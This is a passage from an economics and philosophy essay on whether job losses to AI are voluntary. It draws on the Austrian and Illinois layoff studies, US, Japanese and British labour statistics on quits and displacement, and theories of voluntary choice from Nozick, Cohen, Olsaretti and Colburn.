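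In the steel regions, those fragile jobs were already gone when the programme closed. Jäger and colleagues calculated that, if separations are efficient, the separation rate among the remaining jobs should have been about 14 percentage points lower than elsewhere over the next two years. It was 0.8 points higher, and the margin of error ruled out a rate more than 1.2 points lower. Even in shrinking firms, the remaining jobs were no less likely to end.

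A defender of efficient separations could reply that job values change constantly, so a new set of fragile jobs soon replaced the old one. Jäger and colleagues tested this and found that new fragile jobs would have had to replace almost all the old ones within about a year. They think that is implausible, and so do I. They attribute their results to rigid pay, especially between workers of similar standing.

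Suppose two jobs are each worth $4 an hour more to the worker and employer together than their alternatives. In the first, the worker gets $1 of this and the employer $3, and in the second the shares are reversed. An out-of-work benefit then makes not working worth $2 an hour more, so the first worker leaves if the employer cannot raise their pay. Later the benefit is withdrawn, and a fall in sales costs each employer $2 an hour. If pay cannot fall, the second job ends too, even though the first has already gone. With flexible pay, both jobs would have survived both events.

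The pattern was strongest in firms where everyone's pay grew at a similar rate, which fits this explanation. But the men in the study had been in their jobs for about ten years on average, and many would have lost severance pay by quitting. Jäger and colleagues do not claim that most separations in Austria were inefficient.

### Asking people who had just lost a job

For *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* (2023), Davis and Krolikowski invited about 30,500 people who had just started drawing unemployment benefit in Illinois to take an online survey in autumn 2018, and 2,777 completed it. They asked people on permanent layoff whether they would have stayed in their old job for another 12 months at a randomly chosen pay cut of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent.

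The two economists' final figures, in Microeconomic Insights' *Pay cuts versus layoffs*, show that 60.6 percent of those offered a 5 percent pay cut would accept it, compared with 52.3 percent for a 10 percent cut and 32.4 percent for a 25 percent cut. Jobs were plentiful at the time, so more people might say yes in a recession. The answers committed no one to anything, but they seem to have been sincere, since people who said they would accept a cut of 20 or 25 percent later took new jobs paying about 18 percent less on average.

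Fewer than 3 percent had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer before the layoff. Only seven of 2,567 people had raised the subject themselves. So McLaughlin's account of a layoff as a refused pay cut fits very few of these cases. The layoffs may still have been efficient, since a worker and an employer who both see that no wage would save the job have no reason to discuss a cut. About 36 percent of the respondents believed that a cut would not have saved their job, but nearly 40 percent did not know why their employer had not suggested one.

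Davis and Krolikowski counted a layoff as inefficient if the worker would have accepted the proposed pay cut and thought it would have saved the job. After adjusting for people who did not know, they found that 23 percent of permanent layoffs met both conditions for a 5 percent cut and 12 percent did for a 25 percent cut. Overall, they estimate that about a quarter of these layoffs were inefficient, with a plausible range of 12 to 35 percent.

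The main weakness of this estimate is that it relies on workers' guesses about what their employers would have done. A survey of nearly 2,500 Danish firms by Antoine Bertheau and colleagues, which Davis and Krolikowski discuss, reports employers' own answers for the pandemic year 2020. Of the firms that laid people off, 59 percent said pay cuts would not have saved the jobs. But 61 percent also said they did not know how large a cut would have prevented the layoffs, which suggests many had never worked it out.

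Employers have reasons not to propose pay cuts. In the Danish survey, 73 percent said that cutting base pay would damage morale, and 38 percent of the permanently laid-off people in Illinois who refused the proposed cut said it would feel like an insult. Davis and Krolikowski also describe how the tyre maker Firestone demanded concessions on pay and working hours at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, in the 1990s. The rate of defective tyres rose at around the same time, and regulators later linked the company's tyres to 271 deaths. By contrast, when large American airlines cut their pilots' pay by at least 15 percent after the attacks of September 2001, punctuality suffered only slightly and briefly. But the airlines were obviously in trouble, and the pilots could not have earned nearly as much in another occupation.

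If the processor resented a cut to $22 and the value of her work fell from $24 to $21, her employer would be right not to propose the cut. For this reason, some of the jobs that Davis and Krolikowski count as savable may have been impossible to save.

### Whether the results apply to AI layoffs

The Austrian and Illinois layoffs happened before employers could buy software that settles claims or writes code. If the Illinois estimate did hold for AI layoffs, a pay cut would have saved roughly one job in four, but employers would hardly ever have proposed a cut.

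The share could well be lower, because AI can reduce the value of someone's work by much more than 25 percent, the largest pay cut in the Illinois survey. The translator's rate fell by 58 percent. Where software takes over a whole task, the layoff may be more like a firm closing. Only 14 percent of the Illinois workers who lost their jobs in closures met both of Davis and Krolikowski's conditions, compared with 28 percent of all respondents before adjusting for people who did not know.

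A pay cut might also save a job only temporarily. If software can do the processor's work for $24 an hour this year and $18 next year, a wage of $22 keeps her employed for a year. That year may be valuable, since she can look for other work while still being paid, but the job would end anyway.

On the other hand, pay negotiations may fail more often when AI is the reason for the proposed cut. A worker can see an empty order book, but she usually has no idea what a software licence costs or how many of the machine's decisions someone has to correct. If her employer says that her work is now worth only $24, she has good reason to doubt it, and if she refuses the cut because of that doubt, she is not simply choosing to leave. So more AI layoffs could be inefficient than the Illinois figures suggest. I don't know of a study that shows which of these effects is larger.

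Lucas's argument is weakest when a lower wage would have saved the job and the employer never proposed one. The processor would have stayed for $22. Lucas would point out that she can still choose to deliver parcels, but she never had the choice of keeping her job at $22.

The translator's case is different because her pay did adjust. Her clients offered 5 cents a word, she decided it was not enough, and no rate would have suited both sides. Of the five, she best fits McLaughlin's theory, in which it does not matter whether she left her clients or they left her.

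## How surveys sort quits from job losses

Unlike McLaughlin, government statisticians put great weight on who ended a job. They ask about this and the reason, and sort people by the answers. They do not try to find out whether a lower wage would have saved the job, or whether the worker could find other work, such as delivering parcels, within a week.

Surveys ask how a job ended, so they don't need to know what it was worth to the worker and the employer. A claims processor can tell an interviewer in a few seconds that the insurance company she worked for eliminated her job. But her answer covers only how the job ended, and she may report that inaccurately.

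The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data on quits and job losses through a monthly survey of households, a monthly survey of employers, and extra questions that households answer every other January. The definitions differ enough that the same person can count as having quit in both monthly surveys and as displaced in the January questions.

### The monthly household survey

Interviewers ask unemployed people what they were doing before they began to look for work. Those who were working say whether they lost the job, quit it or finished a temporary one. The bureau then sorts all unemployed people into four groups. Job losers are people whose employer ended the job for any reason, including misconduct, people on temporary layoff, and people whose temporary job ended. Job leavers quit and immediately began looking for work. Re-entrants have worked before, but were neither working nor looking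 just before they began their search. New entrants have never worked.

The figures below, for October 2026, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment* (2026).

| Group | People | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job losers | 1,733,000 | 24.7% |
| People whose temporary job ended | 667,000 | 9.5% |
| People on temporary layoff | 766,000 | 10.9% |
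| **All job losers** | **3,166,000** | **45.2%** |
| Job leavers | 766,000 | 10.9% |
| Re-entrants | 2,297,000 | 32.8% |
| New entrants | 778,000 | 11.1% |

Most people who lose a job to AI and immediately start looking for another would count as permanent job losers, who make up only a quarter of the unemployed. That group also includes people who were fired for stealing and people whose employers went bankrupt.

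Someone who loses a job but does not start looking for another at once is counted as a re-entrant when she does start. Suppose the processor spends six months on a bookkeeping course after her layoff and then applies for jobs. She is now in the same group as a father returning to work after five years at home with his children, and the table no longer shows that an employer ended her job. Nearly a third of unemployed people are re-entrants, and the published figures don't show how many of them originally left work because of a layoff.

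The groups that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls reasons for unemployment describe how each person's search for work began, and the label stays the same for as long as the search lasts. The bureau reported that in October, 27.6 percent of the unemployed, about 2.0 million people, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. A programmer who lost a job and has turned down three offers in that time is still classified as a job loser, and so is one who has had no offers. The table was not designed to show why people stay unemployed, which is what Lucas wanted to know.

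The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly count of permanent job losers gives a rough check on whether permanent layoffs are leaving more people unemployed. It fell 14 percent, from 2,008,000 in January 2026 to 1,733,000 in October. Both months use the same population estimates, so the January break that distorted the labour force figures does not affect the comparison. A large wave of AI layoffs would probably have raised the count, unless the people affected quickly found other work or stopped looking. Small movements mean little, however. The number of job leavers rose from 793,000 in July to 914,000 in August, then fell to 741,000 in September, a swing that is hard to explain except by sampling error.

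### What employers report

For its monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the bureau also asks a sample of employers how many people left their payrolls. Employers report these departures as quits, layoffs and discharges, or other separations, which are mainly retirements, transfers to another site and deaths.

The "layoffs and discharges" category includes workers whose jobs the employer eliminated, seasonal workers let go at the end of the season, and people dismissed for bad work or bad behaviour. An employer that eliminates the jobs of 40 claims processors and fires one more for fraud reports 41 layoffs and discharges.

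In November 2025, employers reported 5.1 million separations, including 3.2 million quits and 1.7 million layoffs and discharges, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Quits were almost twice as common as layoffs, although job losers outnumber job leavers by four to one among the unemployed. Both are true because many people who quit already have another job and are never unemployed. The quitters whom the household survey counts as unemployed are an unusual minority.

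*U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years* (Gresser, 2026) adds up the monthly JOLTS figures and reports 17.6 million layoffs and discharges in 2022, 19.9 million in 2023, 20.0 million in 2024 and 21.2 million in 2025. The increase brought layoffs back to about their pre-pandemic level, which averaged 21.7 million a year from 2015 to 2019. Each day, about 161 million people go to work and roughly 60,000 of them lose their jobs.

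Donovan and Labonte (2018) used the same survey in *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers*, a briefing for the US Congress, to describe how often Americans leave jobs by choice. From 2015 to 2017 there were 57.8 million layoffs and discharges, and 113.2 million departures in which workers "willingly left their jobs". They concluded that separations are largely voluntary, which goes further than the data allow. Employers record a quit when a worker hands in notice, whatever the reason, so a call-centre agent who resigned because half of his team was about to lose their jobs would count as having left willingly. The total also counts departures, not people, so a barista who changes cafés three times in a year adds three to it.

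JOLTS is useful for studying AI job losses mainly because it includes people who found new work within days, whom the monthly household survey would probably miss. Its weakness is that employers don't give reasons for layoffs. They also report totals without names, so nobody can check an employer's account of a departure against the worker's.

### Who counts as displaced

The third source, the Displaced Worker Supplement, comes closest to the ordinary idea of losing a job through no fault of one's own. Every second January since 1984, interviewers for the household survey have asked additional questions about jobs that people lost in the previous three calendar years. Officials use the results to plan and fund training programmes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, its request for approval to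 ask the questions again. The supplement has few alternatives, and a separate count of mass layoffs ended in 2013. That count covered cases where at least 50 people from one workplace claimed unemployment benefit within five weeks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) gives the survey's 2026 wording. Interviewers first ask whether each household member aged 20 or over lost or left a job between January 2023 and December 2025 because the plant or company closed or moved, because the position or shift was abolished, because there was insufficient work, or for "another similar reason". If so, they ask which of six reasons fits best. Only three of the six make someone a displaced worker. The examples in the table are invented.

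| Reason | Displaced? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or company closed down or moved | Yes | A publisher closes its translation office |
| Insufficient work | Yes | A law firm has too few documents left for six paralegals to review |
| Position or shift abolished | Yes | An insurer's software takes over routine claims |
| Seasonal job completed | No | A warehouse lets its Christmas staff go |
| Self-operated business failed | No | An illustrator who works for herself runs out of clients |
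| Some other reason | No | A firm dismisses a salesman who missed his targets |

People who give one of the three qualifying reasons then answer questions about the lost job, such as what it paid and how long they held it. Those who held it for at least three years are "long-tenured", and most of the detail the bureau publishes is about them.

The supplement's first question includes people who "lose a job or leave one", so it can count someone as displaced whom the monthly survey counts as a job leaver. Suppose a paralegal hears in February that her office will close in June. She resigns in April and starts looking for work. In the monthly survey she is a job leaver, and her employer reports a quit. In the supplement she is a displaced worker, because she left because of the closure. Many workers could do this, since about 45 percent of long-tenured workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 had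 written notice that their jobs would end.

The definition depends less on who ended the job than on why the job was ending. Donovan and Labonte describe displacement as involuntary, and explain that policymakers care about it because it tends to come from economic conditions or changes in production, not from a worker's performance. That explains why the paralegal is counted even though she resigned, and why the salesman is not, even though he was fired. It does not explain why the bureau leaves out the illustrator, who may have lost her clients to the same software that led the publisher to close its translation office. She is left out because displaced workers must have been employees, which excludes all self-employed people, including those who have set up a company.

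The supplement counted 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025, including 3.3 million long-tenured workers and 4.1 million who had held the job for less than three years. The survey of employers recorded about 61 million layoffs and discharges over the same three years, roughly eight times as many.

Most of the gap arises because the surveys are meant to count different things. Donovan and Labonte point out that the employers' figures include people fired for cause and can include one worker several times. A roofer whose jobs end in March, July and November adds three to the employers' total but at most one to the number of displaced workers, and none if he says the work was seasonal. It is unclear how much of the gap remains after such cases, but some of the remainder is probably due to people forgetting a job or not thinking it worth mentioning.

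### More abolished positions

The total of 7.4 million was 1.2 million higher than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Among long-tenured workers, one reason for job loss accounted for most of the rise. The earlier figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024).

| Reason given by long-tenured displaced workers | 2021–23 | 2023–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
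| Position or shift abolished | 967,000 (37.5%) | 1,477,000 (44.4%) | +510,000 |
| Plant or company closed down or moved | 941,000 (36.5%) | 1,084,000 (32.6%) | +143,000 |
| Insufficient work | 670,000 (26.0%) | 762,000 (22.9%) | +92,000 |
| All | 2,578,000 | 3,324,000 | +746,000 |

Both periods include 2023, so the change comes entirely from replacing 2021 and 2022 with 2024 and 2025, roughly when employers began to use chatbots and coding tools widely. Both surveys asked the same questions, so a change of wording can't explain the difference.

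Chance is a more serious possibility. The *Supporting Statement* reports that there are 132 million American households and that interviewers reach about 40,000 of them each month, so each household reached stands for about 3,300. The two columns therefore rest on the answers of roughly 800 and 1,000 displaced people. If they were simple random samples, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 percentage points between them. The actual survey is somewhat less precise, but the rise of 6.9 points is probably real.

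The answer "position abolished" records what the employer did but not why, so it does not show whether AI had much to do with the job loss. An insurer may abolish positions because it bought claims software, merged with a competitor, moved the work to Manila or decided it had hired too many people in 2021. Interviewers do not ask for the reason, and they will not ask in January 2028 either unless the bureau changes its planned questionnaire.

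The industries in which people lost jobs give some indirect but mixed evidence on whether AI was a cause. The largest rise was in manufacturing, where the number of displaced long-tenured workers went up by 215,000, more than a quarter of the whole increase. Office software is unlikely to have caused most of that. In professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and computer consulting, the number rose from 268,000 to 389,000. In finance and insurance it rose from 138,000 to 229,000. AI can do many of the tasks in these industries, so one would expect such increases if it were costing people jobs. But in the information industry, which includes software publishers, news and film, the number hardly changed, going from 111,000 to 108,000.

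In insurance alone, the estimated number of displaced workers rose from 30,000 to 78,000. At 3,300 workers per sampled household, that is an increase from about nine people in the sample to about two dozen. This is weaker support for the claims processor's story than it first appears, because a few different households in the sample could have produced a very different figure.

Among displaced women, the share whose position or shift was eliminated rose from 40.5 to 49.5 percent, compared with a rise from 35.1 to 39.8 percent among men. Women hold most clerical jobs in the United States, and much clerical work is the kind that software now does. But the same pattern would appear if employers had cut office jobs for some other reason. Government job cuts may also have contributed, since the number of long-tenured government workers who were displaced rose from 124,000 to 179,000.

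If AI caused all of the 510,000 additional abolished positions, it would account for about 15 percent of the long-tenured displaced, but less than 1 percent of the 61 million layoffs and discharges in those three years. The true number could be lower, since employers abolish positions for many other reasons. It could in principle be higher, because a decline in other causes may have hidden some job losses due to AI, and because some people who lost jobs to AI will have answered "insufficient work". A paralegal whose firm needs two reviewers instead of six could honestly give either answer. The figures include no one who lost a job after December 2025.

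The rise still shows that employers were more likely than in the earlier period to keep the workplace open and eliminate particular posts within it. A general recovery in spending would less obviously help the workers who lost those posts than it would help somebody whose factory had too few orders.

### Rules in other countries

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for labour statistics, defines unemployment much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does, without testing whether it is voluntary. An unemployed person who resigned counts the same as one whose workshop burned down. Sorting people by how they left their last job is a separate step after the count.

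Japan's Labour Force Survey also divides unemployed people who left a job into an involuntary group and a group who left for their own reasons. People who are looking for work without having just left a job come under a separate heading. The involuntary group includes people who left because of the employer's circumstances, reached a compulsory retirement age or came to the end of a contract. Unlike American statisticians, Japan's use "involuntary" as a heading in their main tables.

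Japan's survey counts an office worker who has to retire at 60 and then looks for another job as involuntarily unemployed, although he may have known the date for thirty years. De Vroey argued that whether we call someone's unemployment voluntary depends on how much foresight we expect of him. The Japanese category is generous on this point, because it depends only on whether the worker decided to leave.

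In Britain, the relevant figures cover redundancy, which means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the post filled. The Office for National Statistics estimates redundancies from a household survey. It counts people who took voluntary redundancy along with those whose employers selected them, because in both cases the post was surplus.

The call-centre agent who accepted a payment to leave would therefore probably count as redundant in Britain. In Japan he might well count as having left for his own reasons, if that is how he explained it to the interviewer. Neither classification would be a mistake, because the British one depends on whether the post disappeared and the Japanese one on who decided that the worker should leave.

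### How far to trust the answers

All of these figures depend on somebody describing the end of a job accurately. One reason to expect fairly honest answers from American households is that they gain nothing by lying. The monthly survey doesn't ask about unemployment benefits, and nobody's claim depends on it. Some people may still misreport out of embarrassment, and a man whose manager told him to resign or be fired could truthfully say either that he quit or that he lost his job.

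The economists Aaron Flaaen, Matthew Shapiro and Isaac Sorkin tested answers from a household survey in 2019. They linked workers' stated reasons for leaving a job to administrative data showing whether the employer was losing a large part of its workforce at the time. Researchers who have only the administrative data usually assume that people who leave a firm during a mass layoff did not choose to go. The study of Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in 1982 relied on this kind of assumption.

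When firms shrank sharply, workers left at higher rates for every kind of stated reason, including ones that sound voluntary, such as going to a different job. But Flaaen and his colleagues also found that the later earnings of people who left during a mass layoff differed a good deal according to the reason they had given, so a researcher who ignored those reasons would group together workers whose situations were different.

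The layoffs may also have affected people who said they quit. A worker who sees colleagues laid off every Friday has a good reason to accept a job offer she would have turned down a year earlier. She quit, but she would probably have stayed if the firm had been healthy. Neither the payroll records nor her one-word answer captures both facts. The "lose a job or leave one" wording of the displaced worker questions is meant to capture both, but it works only if she sees the layoffs as her reason for leaving and says so.

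If an insurer halves its claims department over two years, some processors will quit before they are laid off, and the insurer may lay off fewer people than it had planned. Its layoff figures would then understate the number of jobs eliminated.

The displaced worker figures also miss job losses that people forget. Interviews in January 2026 covered jobs that had ended as long ago as January 2023. Someone who was out of work for ten days in the spring of 2023 and has since had two other jobs may forget that job loss. The supplement originally asked about the previous five years, so successive surveys overlapped. Economists who compared them found that people reported fewer job losses for a given year the longer ago it was. Since 1994 the bureau has asked about three years instead, which reduces the undercount but does not eliminate it.

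People are more likely to remember losing a job they held for eight years than one they held for eight weeks, so the count of long-tenured workers is probably the more reliable. Both recent surveys looked back three years, so forgetting should have affected them about equally and cannot easily explain the rise in abolished positions.

One person generally answers for the whole household, so the person describing a job loss is often not the worker who lost the job. The extra questions take about two minutes on average. A husband will know that his wife lost her job at the bank, but he may not know whether the bank abolished her position or had too little work for her, or that her team had started using an AI system. Confusing the two reasons doesn't change the total, because both count as displacement, but it makes the split between them less certain than the decimal places suggest.

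In January 2024, interviewers got no interview from 30.6 percent of eligible households, and 8.3 percent of the people in responding households did not answer the supplement. The bureau compensates by giving more weight to the people who did answer, which works well if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Someone who has just lost a job may be easier to find at home than most people, or may have moved in with a relative and be much harder to find, so it is hard to tell which way the error goes.

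### The five cases under American rules

The next table shows how surveys would classify the five invented workers, assuming those out of work start looking for a job straight away.

| Worker | Monthly household survey | Survey of employers | Displaced worker questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims processor | Job loser | Layoff | Displaced |
| Programmer | Job loser | Layoff | Displaced |
| Translator | Job loser or job leaver, depending on her answer | Not covered | Not displaced |
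| Graduate | New entrant, or re-entrant if he has worked before | Not covered | Not displaced |
| Call-centre agent | Job leaver | Probably a quit | Depends on the reason he gives |

The claims processor is the easy case. Her insurer ended the job, she did nothing to cause the loss, and all three sources count it as a job loss rather than a quit. The supplement would include her even if she had spent six months on the bookkeeping course or stopped looking for work, because interviewers ask about the job she lost as well as her current search. Of the three sources, only the supplement would connect a person who has stopped looking for work with the layoff that led them to stop.

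The programmer gets the same entries, and turning down $60,000 changes none of them, although by De Vroey's test she is voluntarily unemployed.

The household survey's question does not suit the translator, who neither lost a job nor quit one in the ordinary sense. If she told the interviewer that she had quit, the survey would count her as a job leaver, and if she said that her work had dried up, it would probably count her as a job loser. In the January questions, the closest answer is that her business failed, which excludes her from the count of displaced workers. A translator on a publisher's payroll who lost the same work to the same software would be included. The official count could therefore miss a large part of AI's effect on occupations where many people work for themselves, such as translation and illustration.

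The graduate has no job loss to report. The survey of employers counts job openings, but only those an employer is trying to fill, and his firm never advertised one.

How the surveys classify the agent depends most on how he describes leaving his job. He resigned, so in the monthly survey he is a job leaver, and his employer would probably report a quit. In January the interviewer would ask whether he had left because his position was abolished, or for a similar reason. His position still existed on the day he signed, and the company had not decided whether to cut it. He would be counted among the 7.4 million displaced workers if he answered "position abolished" but not if he answered "some other reason", although the offer, the threat and the payment were the same.

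## Buyouts and pressured resignations: choosing without an acceptable alternative

The call-centre agent resigned, and the surveys can classify him only by the reason he gives. Philosophers who write about voluntary choice would ask what else he could have done and whether he signed because his other options were so bad. Most of them were writing about poor workers who accept dangerous jobs, but their arguments apply equally to people who leave jobs.

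### Nozick: what other people had a right to do

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian Robert Nozick anticipated the objection that a worker who takes a bad job because everything else is worse does not take it voluntarily. He answered that whether the choice is voluntary depends on what limits the worker's options. If nature limits them, the choice is voluntary. For example, a man who would rather fly unaided still walks voluntarily. If other people limit them, whether the choice is voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

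Nozick imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, so the next two can't marry their first choices. The rest pair off in the same way, until the last woman and man can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other 25. Nozick says that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose somebody else. By the same reasoning, he says, a worker who must take a job or starve chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

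He also considered an orchestra that made good money only while Arturo Toscanini conducted it. If Toscanini retired, most of the musicians would probably end up in much worse jobs, but Nozick thought this gave them no right to a say in the decision. By his reasoning, claims processors would likewise have no right to a say in whether their insurer buys claims software, even if they ended up in worse jobs as a result.

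This account explains why a person can be disappointed without anyone having wronged her. But it makes voluntariness depend on a theory of rights. Suppose two call centres make the same threat to the same kind of worker, and only one of them has the right to carry it out. The workers face the same options and sign for the same reasons, yet for Nozick only the worker whose employer has that right signs voluntarily.

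### Cohen: forced to do what one also chooses

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, made this objection in the 1980s with the example of a prisoner. If a court was right to lock a man up, Nozick's account seems to imply that nobody is forcing him to stay in his cell, which is absurd.

Cohen's own argument starts from how people ordinarily use the word "forced". Someone who says that debts forced her to sell her house means that she had no reasonable alternative. She could still have stopped paying and waited for the bank to evict her, so she was forced to sell and also chose to. If Cohen is right, Lucas's point that the unemployed can always take some miserable job shows that they choose unemployment, but they may still be forced into it.

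Cohen also thought that a group can lack a freedom that each of its members has. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave if nobody else is trying to, but the door will let only one person out, so the other nine must stay. Cohen thought workers were in a similar position, because any one of them might escape wage labour by opening a shop, but there is room for only a limited number of shops.

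The agent's team is in the same position. If it has 40 members and the voice system will leave work for 20, any one agent can turn down the payment and hope to stay, and his choice may affect which 20 people leave. But 20 will lose their jobs even if all 40 turn it down.

### Olsaretti: why the person chose

Serena Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) distinguishes being free to do something from doing it voluntarily. She gives two examples, which Colburn retells in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008). Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, but she likes it there and would stay even without the fence. She therefore stays voluntarily, although she is not free to leave.

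Olsaretti uses the distinction against an argument she attributes to Nozick, which Iwao Hirose's review, *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, sets out in three steps. An employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights, an employer who does not infringe her rights does not make her unfree, and a worker who is not unfree acts voluntarily. Olsaretti accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but denies the third, because no one has made Daisy unfree and she still does not stay voluntarily.

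Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. An objective standard determines what is acceptable, not the person's own taste, so someone who will drink only champagne cannot claim that he was forced to drink it at a party.

On this view, a resignation is involuntary only if the worker resigns because she has no acceptable alternative. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, points out that a person may know that the alternative to her job is starvation and still do the job voluntarily, if she would have taken it anyway. So when two people with the same prospects resign, only one of them may be doing so voluntarily.

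### Colburn's two amendments

Ben Colburn accepted the definition but thought it needed developing in two ways, one of which concerns mistaken beliefs. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe to save her life. The gun is empty, so she has an acceptable alternative but does not know it. The same robber later threatens Grace, another manager, who has heard about this. She assumes the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, but this time it is loaded. Colburn concludes that Hilda acted non-voluntarily and Grace voluntarily, because what matters is each manager's reason for acting.

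Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, called this point "entirely well-taken", but asked whether only some kinds of belief should count. Her later definition, as Bornschein quotes it, refers to the alternatives that "the chooser believes she faces". This change matters for buyouts because employers know much more than workers about which jobs they plan to cut. If the call-centre company was bluffing about layoffs and the agent believed it, he is like Hilda. A colleague who thought it was a bluff, and signed because she wanted to go back to college, is like Grace, even if the layoffs turned out to be real. Nozick might agree about the agent for a different reason, since he thought people have a right not to be defrauded.

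Colburn's other amendment counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, which includes harm to people whose welfare she treats as her own. If moral unacceptability also counted, a strong swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because no other course is morally acceptable would be acting non-voluntarily, and it would be odd to praise him for it.

Colburn tests this on Carlos, who takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. That choice is non-voluntary. If Carlos could also grow coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, but refuses because he thinks it wrong, Colburn accepts that he takes the pesticide job voluntarily. He adds that society may still have other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions. Olsaretti disagreed, arguing that the moral character of the options should be able to affect whether a choice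 is voluntary.

One of the agent's colleagues could be in a position like Carlos's. The company assures her that her job is safe and asks her to spend six weeks correcting the voice system's mistakes so that the system can replace others on the team. She thinks that would be a betrayal and resigns. Colburn would call her resignation voluntary, because staying would not have harmed her. Olsaretti's position is compatible with calling it non-voluntary. Colburn's answer seems the better description of what she did, since she gave up a secure job on principle. Calling her resignation voluntary does not mean she should get no help, and Colburn would not claim that it does.

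### How bad is unacceptable?

All of this depends on which alternatives are acceptable. Olsaretti suggests a standard of well-being. An option that would leave someone without basic needs such as food, water and shelter, for example, would be unacceptable. Colburn adds that the loss has to be more than a person could reasonably be expected to bear, and that each option has to be judged on its own merits. A generous buyout therefore does not by itself make turning it down unacceptable.

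The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, thought the idea of an unacceptable option was confused. He argued that if a worker took a job, it was evidently acceptable to her: "Nothing is really unacceptable; if it can be chosen." This is mostly a play on words, since Olsaretti means options that fall below a standard, and people choose those all the time. De Jasay's better argument is that acceptability comes in degrees. The income people consider barely acceptable might be many times higher in a rich country than in a poor one. But people often draw lines on continuous scales, as governments do when they set a poverty line or a legal limit for alcohol in drivers' blood. The exact position of such a line is somewhat arbitrary, and cases near it are hard to decide, but many other cases are clear.

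Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, points out that people often choose an option both because it attracts them and because they dislike the alternatives. For such cases, Olsaretti proposes asking whether the person would have made the same choice if she had had an acceptable alternative. Hyams objects that this does not settle which acceptable alternative to imagine, because the person might have preferred some of them to what she chose, but not others.

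Whether the translator's exit was voluntary depends on the pay in the imagined alternative. Suppose she could live on 6 cents a word, or $150 a day, but finds correcting machine output so dull that she would do it only for 8 cents or more. She would still have stopped if the alternative paid 6 cents, which makes her exit voluntary, but she would have carried on at 9 cents, which makes it non-voluntary. The definition gives no reason to prefer either figure.

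Hyams also argues that Olsaretti fitted her account of voluntariness to her judgments about who should bear the consequences of a choice, so the account cannot explain those judgments. A benefits office that used it would have the same problem, because it would decide who chose to leave partly by deciding who deserved benefits.

### The agent and the translator

To see how the threat of layoffs affects the agent's decision, suppose he earns $800 a week. The company offers 12 weeks' pay, $9,600, to anyone who resigns now, and will give four weeks' pay, $3,200, to anyone it lays off later. His job rent, which is how much more keeping the job is worth to him than being out of work, is $12,000. This example leaves out unemployment benefit for now.

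If his job were safe, he would turn down the $9,600, because keeping the job is worth $12,000 to him. But the company will lay off half the team at random, so refusing gives him an even chance of $12,000 or $3,200, an average of $7,600, and he signs. Any agent whose job rent is between $9,600 and $16,000 would likewise resign only because of the threat of layoffs.

For Nozick, the agent still signs voluntarily, so long as the company had a right to cut the jobs and told the truth about its plans. For Cohen, he chose to sign, and the only remaining question is whether refusing would have been reasonable. Under Olsaretti's definition, he signs voluntarily if savings or a partner's salary would let him afford the bad outcome of refusing, even though the threat changed his mind. If $3,200 would not cover rent and food until he found work, and he signed for that reason, he probably did not sign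 voluntarily. The definition does not specify how likely the bad outcome must be for signing to count as involuntary, and here the chance is only even.

Concluding that a non-voluntary resignation should not bind the agent would be risky, because a company that could not rely on his resignation would have less reason to pay him for it. Bornschein similarly argues that if courts refused to enforce contracts that very poor people signed for lack of an acceptable alternative, others would stop making contracts with them.

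Nozick would say that the translator's clients were entitled to offer 5 cents a word and she was entitled to refuse. For Olsaretti, whether she left voluntarily depends on whether she could live on $125 a day before tax and expenses, which is $30,000 over 240 working days. If she has no children and rents are low, that might be enough, and then she left voluntarily, even though accepting the rate would have cut her income by more than half. A translator with two children in an expensive city may have had no acceptable way to continue. McLaughlin's theory applies equally well to both women and does not take this difference into account.

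### Buyouts and dismissals in practice

Real offers are often less clear than the agent's. In June 2025 Google offered buyouts to American staff in the division that runs its search and advertising products. The division's head, Nick Fox, told staff he hoped that people who were excited about their work and doing it well would stay, and described the payment as a way out for those who felt out of step with the company's strategy or were struggling to meet expectations. The offer was connected with AI only in that Google was holding down other costs while it spent heavily on AI. Somebody who was bored and had another job lined up could accept such an offer voluntarily, but if somebody accepted because they read it as a warning, their choice might not be voluntary.

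The Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave its staff a real alternative only after a dispute. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after bringing in an AI voice bot. A union challenged the decision, and in August the bank apologised and said it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant. It let the workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another part of the bank and leaving. Under Olsaretti's original definition, anyone who then left had an acceptable alternative. Under the version that includes beliefs, it also matters whether the worker trusted the bank not to try to cut the job again a year later.

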